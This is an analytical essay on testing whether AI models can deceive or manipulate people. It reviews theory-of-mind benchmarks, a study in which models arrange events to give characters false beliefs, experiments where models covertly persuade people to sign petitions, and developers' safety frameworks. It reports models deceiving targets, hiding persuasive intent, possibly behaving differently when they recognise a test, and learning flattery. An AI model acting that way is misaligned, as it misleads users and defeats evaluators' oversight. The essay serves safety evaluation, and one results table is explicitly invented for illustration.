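A model with the ability may also well fail the test. Aoshima and Akiyama gave each model a story, a question and two options, followed by the word "Answer:", and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B". The models saw no worked examples and could not reason before answering. This treats all models alike, but it may hide abilities that a different prompt would bring out. For example, GPT-4 rarely fooled Hagendorff's forewarned burglar until it was prompted to think step by step. Models can also recognise some tests as tests and may behave differently in them.

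Aoshima and Akiyama also compared five of the models with earlier versions that had learned only to predict text. The finished versions were better at basic reading questions, but all five were worse at predicting what the victim of a deception would do. Following instructions better also makes a model more useful to a fraudster, but a developer who looked only at the prediction score might think the later training had made the models safer.

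### Three ways a test can mislead

A mindreading test and a deception can come apart in at least three ways.

| Test result | What the model does elsewhere | Reason for the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a mindreading test | Deceives ordinary people | The deception does not require the tested ability |
| Passes by a shortcut | Fails to deceive a careful target | The test does not require the ability either |
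| Fails questions about beliefs | Creates false beliefs by acting | The model uses an ability that the questions did not reveal |

A model that fails a mindreading test may still deceive ordinary people. In MindGames, for example, o3 almost never persuaded the rational bot but persuaded about half of its human targets. An inability argument based on such a test is therefore invalid if it covers everyone the model might talk to. The argument could still support a narrower claim, such as that the model cannot hide sabotage for months from an investigator who keeps asking new questions.

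A model that passes a test by a shortcut may be less dangerous than it looks. Nobody would use its score to argue that it is unable to deceive, but the score can distort that argument about another model. Suppose a model gets 95% on false-belief stories because it assumes that somebody is always mistaken. Its successor tracks what characters believe, and gets 85% both when the character is right and when the character is wrong. On a test with only false-belief stories, the successor scores lower, and a developer could wrongly conclude that it is less able to deceive careful people.

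A model may also fail questions about beliefs but succeed when it has to act. This is the reverse of the mouldy crisps problem, where models correctly identified what Mary believed but could not predict what she would do. In this case, an inability argument based on questions is invalid if the harm comes from what the model does. Until recently there was little evidence about how often this happens.

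### Arranging events to create a belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, by Ben Slater and colleagues, reversed the false-belief task. Normally, a model reads about Sally and Anne and predicts where Sally will look. In this version, the model played Anne's part and had to arrange events so that the characters ended up with particular beliefs. In one example, a laptop has to end up in reception while a character called Olivia sits in the cafeteria, believing it is still in the break room.

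The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. If the model moves the laptop while Olivia is still there, she sees it go. The model can only move people and objects and change properties such as the laptop's charge, so it cannot tell her anything.

The researchers created 120 goals and set each in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. Of these, 440 involved at least one false belief and 160 involved only true ones. Some tasks required beliefs about beliefs, such as giving one character a false belief about what another thinks. Six models attempted every task. Forty people attempted 15 each, so the human results cover every task once.

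| | Success with false beliefs | Success with true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 88% |
| People | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 86% |

GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of all tasks and was the only model to outperform people. Its whole lead came from the false-belief tasks.

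The human participants were online workers, not skilled deceivers, and had up to five attempts to pass each of two simple practice tasks. They moved characters around a picture of the rooms because people in a pilot study had done unexpectedly badly with a text version like the one the models used. Experts with more at stake might do better.

It is only weakly reassuring that every model was better at giving someone a true belief than a false one. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, because models may then find honest uses of this skill easier than deceptive ones. But people showed the same pattern, probably because the false-belief tasks are harder. Letting someone watch is enough to give them a true belief, while giving them a false one also requires controlling what they miss. The two old Haiku models may have succeeded with true beliefs just by doing everything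 in front of everyone. GPT-5 scored only eight percentage points higher with true beliefs than with false ones, compared with 35 for people, and the researchers note that its gap was much smaller than other models'.

Moving a task from a hotel to a wedding reception changes only the names of things, so it should not affect someone who understands the task. Across the five settings, the standard deviation of GPT-5's success rate was about five percentage points, versus about one for people. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may lack a single general ability and rely more on associations between words. But with 120 tasks per setting, chance alone can shift a success rate by a few points, so the larger spread is only weak evidence of brittleness.

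The characters in these tasks also go wherever the model sends them without asking why, whereas a real Olivia might wonder why someone wanted her out of the room. The tasks also gave the model goals without reasons, so its success shows what it can do but not whether it would choose to deceive anyone.

### Questions compared with actions

Slater and colleagues also made a question version of each task. They generated a story in which the goal came true and asked the model about every part of it, such as where the laptop is and where Olivia thinks it is. To pass, a model had to answer every question correctly. The next table shows how often models then succeeded when they had to act in the false-belief tasks.

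| Model | Success in action after passing the questions | Success in action after failing the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 of 338 (82%) | 74 of 102 (73%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 of 355 (52%) | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 of 356 (38%) | 26 of 84 (31%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 of 370 (36%) | 16 of 70 (23%) |

When GPT-5 fails the questions for a task, an evaluator who concludes that it could not create the false belief in that task would be wrong 73% of the time. The same inference about Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be wrong 31% of the time.

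The researchers measure how much a failure on the questions reveals about action with the formula

L = (P(fails in action | fails questions) − P(fails in action)) / (1 − P(fails in action))

*L* is 1 if failing the questions guarantees failing in action, and 0 if it makes no difference. GPT-5 failed in action on 90 of the 440 false-belief tasks, and on 28 of the 102 where it had failed the questions:

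L = (28/102 − 90/440) / (1 − 90/440) ≈ 0.09

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *L* is 0.36. A strong inability argument would need a value close to 1, and neither model comes near it.

GPT-5 passed 77% of the question versions and 80% of the tasks in action, so its overall score would not have misled anyone in this way. But an evaluator would go wrong by treating particular failures as proof that the model can't carry out particular deceptions. Some of the failures may have been slips, because one wrong answer fails the whole set. A generated story may also be harder to follow than a plan the model makes itself.

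Slater and colleagues do not know why the link between passing questions about a task and succeeding at it in action is so weak for GPT-5. They suggest that models trained to act as agents may handle a task better when it calls for action. Adding harder tasks did not strengthen the link. Across the expanded set, GPT-5 succeeded in action on 73% of the tasks whose questions it had passed and 68% of the tasks whose questions it had failed.

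### Changing what people do

A test that replaces Olivia with real people still has to measure the right thing. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared people's attitudes with their behaviour in two experiments, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. A model tried to persuade some participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear war or the treatment of pigs, and was told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. A control group talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling. The researchers counted people as signing only if they entered their name and email address and submitted the petition.

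In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. They also raised by 11.3 points the share who kept a donation with the organisation behind the petition instead of switching it to another charity. In the second experiment, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points.

The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed.

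Telling a model to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, as in the earlier political experiments, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures.

| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies available, model chooses | 23.7 points |
| Plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Build up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
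| Provide facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

One reason is that the two effects occurred mainly in different people. Attitudes changed most among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased most among those who did. An evaluation that measured only attitudes would largely miss people who already agreed and needed only prompting to act.

All eight strategies increased petition signing considerably, and the differences between them were fairly small. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to talk to the model at all may matter more than the choice of technique. This fits the idea that a persuader can be effective without much insight into individuals, though the experiments did not test how well the models understood anyone. The researchers paid participants, and signing a petition takes little effort, so the effects may be smaller in other settings.

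People can sign a petition without having been deceived. But losing money to fraud, like signing a petition, involves an action, so a test that records only whether people believe a fraudster's story could similarly misjudge the danger.

### Definitions of manipulation risk

The EU's rules and Google's safety framework both define manipulation by its effect on people, and neither requires the AI to have theory of mind. OpenAI has left persuasion out of its framework since April 2025.

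The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on August 2, 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" (quoted in European Partnership for Democracy, 2025), and it covers only manipulation that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

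*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's full text, which defines deception as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". This definition is close to functional deception and covers a model that misleads people by a shortcut. The Code's list of relevant capabilities includes manipulating, persuading and deceiving, but not theory of mind. The Code also asks developers to consider a model's tendency to deceive and how many people use the model. It remains unclear whether a chatbot's misleading users as a side effect of training would count as "strategic" and so as harmful manipulation.

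Even when a risk is defined by its effects, developers may not measure those effects. But the Code requires test results to be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must also seriously try to bring out a model's abilities, for example with better prompts, tools or further training, and must test the model under the conditions in which people will use it. A few written questions about Sally and Anne would hardly meet these standards as a test of manipulation.

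Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm would likely result. Google calls this threshold exploratory. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company's tests include human participants, as the DeepMind study of manipulative tactics did.

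Google also makes an explicit inability argument. It accepts a model that reaches none of its thresholds because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This argument is stronger than one based on mindreading, because a model that cannot change people's beliefs and behaviour cannot manipulate them, whatever it understands about them. However, the tests may miss this ability, since results from one country or subject may not carry over to another.

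Google's manipulation category covers people who misuse a model, and a separate threshold covers a model's own ability to get around human oversight. Flattery that a model learned from user ratings does not fit neatly into either.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, but the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead address persuasion through its written rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore stop specifically evaluating how persuasive its models were, although recent ones had already reached its "medium" level of risk. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now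 treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

One argument for this approach is that investigations of misuse can find real influence campaigns that a laboratory test would never reproduce. But investigators look for people who abuse the product, so they may miss a model that misleads its users without anyone intending it. OpenAI also tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Many small deceptions spread over ordinary conversations could add up to great harm without meeting the last condition.

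### Designing a better test

A test of whether a model can deceive people should measure both what people believe and what they do, because either can change without the other. Researchers would give the model a reason to create a particular false belief, let it talk to participants, and compare them with a control group. For ethical reasons, they would have to use small or fictitious stakes and tell participants the truth afterwards, as in the DeepMind study.

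The researchers should also vary what the model knows about its target, as the MindGames experiments did. If the model does equally well with and without personal information, hiding that information will not protect people much. If it does far better with the information, a developer should not rely on tests with strangers, because a deployed model may have access to a user's emails.

Participants should include people who are hard to fool. Researchers can pay some participants for correct answers so that they think carefully, and make others suspicious by warning them about a specific tactic and letting them check facts. They can also recruit experts where the harm would involve experts. The table shows invented results for a model under two conditions: knowing nothing about the participants, and having a profile of each one.

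| Target | Share of real encounters | Deceived without a profile | Deceived with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90% | 40% | 42% |
| Careful | 9% | 10% | 30% |
| Suspicious and able to check | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Average, weighted by encounters | | 37% | 41% |

The averages in the last row weight each kind of target by how often the model would meet it, as in the formula for coverage. A test with equal numbers of each kind would put the success rate without a profile at 17%, less than half the rate in real use. Developers can estimate the weights from records of how people use their models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting at which the EU's AI Office discussed using such information alongside pre-release tests.

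A profile raises the average by only four points, even though it makes it possible to deceive suspicious targets, who were previously safe. If deceiving a casual user causes a $100 loss and deceiving a suspicious auditor causes a $1 million loss, the expected loss with a profile is $42 per casual user and $200,000 per auditor. Researchers should therefore report the worst case as well as the average, and confirm it with new participants, because the worst result among many small groups may partly reflect chance.

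Rare targets need deliberate recruitment. If suspicious people make up 1% of encounters, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. Suppose the model deceives none of them. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where *n* is the number of people tested. For ten people, *q* is 26%. To bring it down to 1%, the model would have to fail with about 300 people in a row. Even then, a model that made a million attempts on similar people could deceive up to 10,000 of them. A sound inability argument should therefore state the highest success rate that the test leaves open and how many attempts the model is likely to make.

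Such tests are expensive. The EU's Joint Research Centre recommends a tiered strategy in which only some models undergo the costlier safety evaluations. Researchers could use cheaper tests to choose those models, but only if they have shown that models with low scores also tend to have little success at deceiving people. The results for GPT-5 show that this link can weaken as models improve, so researchers would have to keep checking it.

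Developers should also repeat the test after retraining. Google repeats its full assessment of a new version if it finds meaningful new capabilities or better performance that could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It looks for these changes partly with general benchmarks, though it may also run lighter versions of its risk tests. A reward model made Llama-3.1-8B about three points more persuasive without making it larger or generally more capable, and general benchmarks could easily miss such a change.
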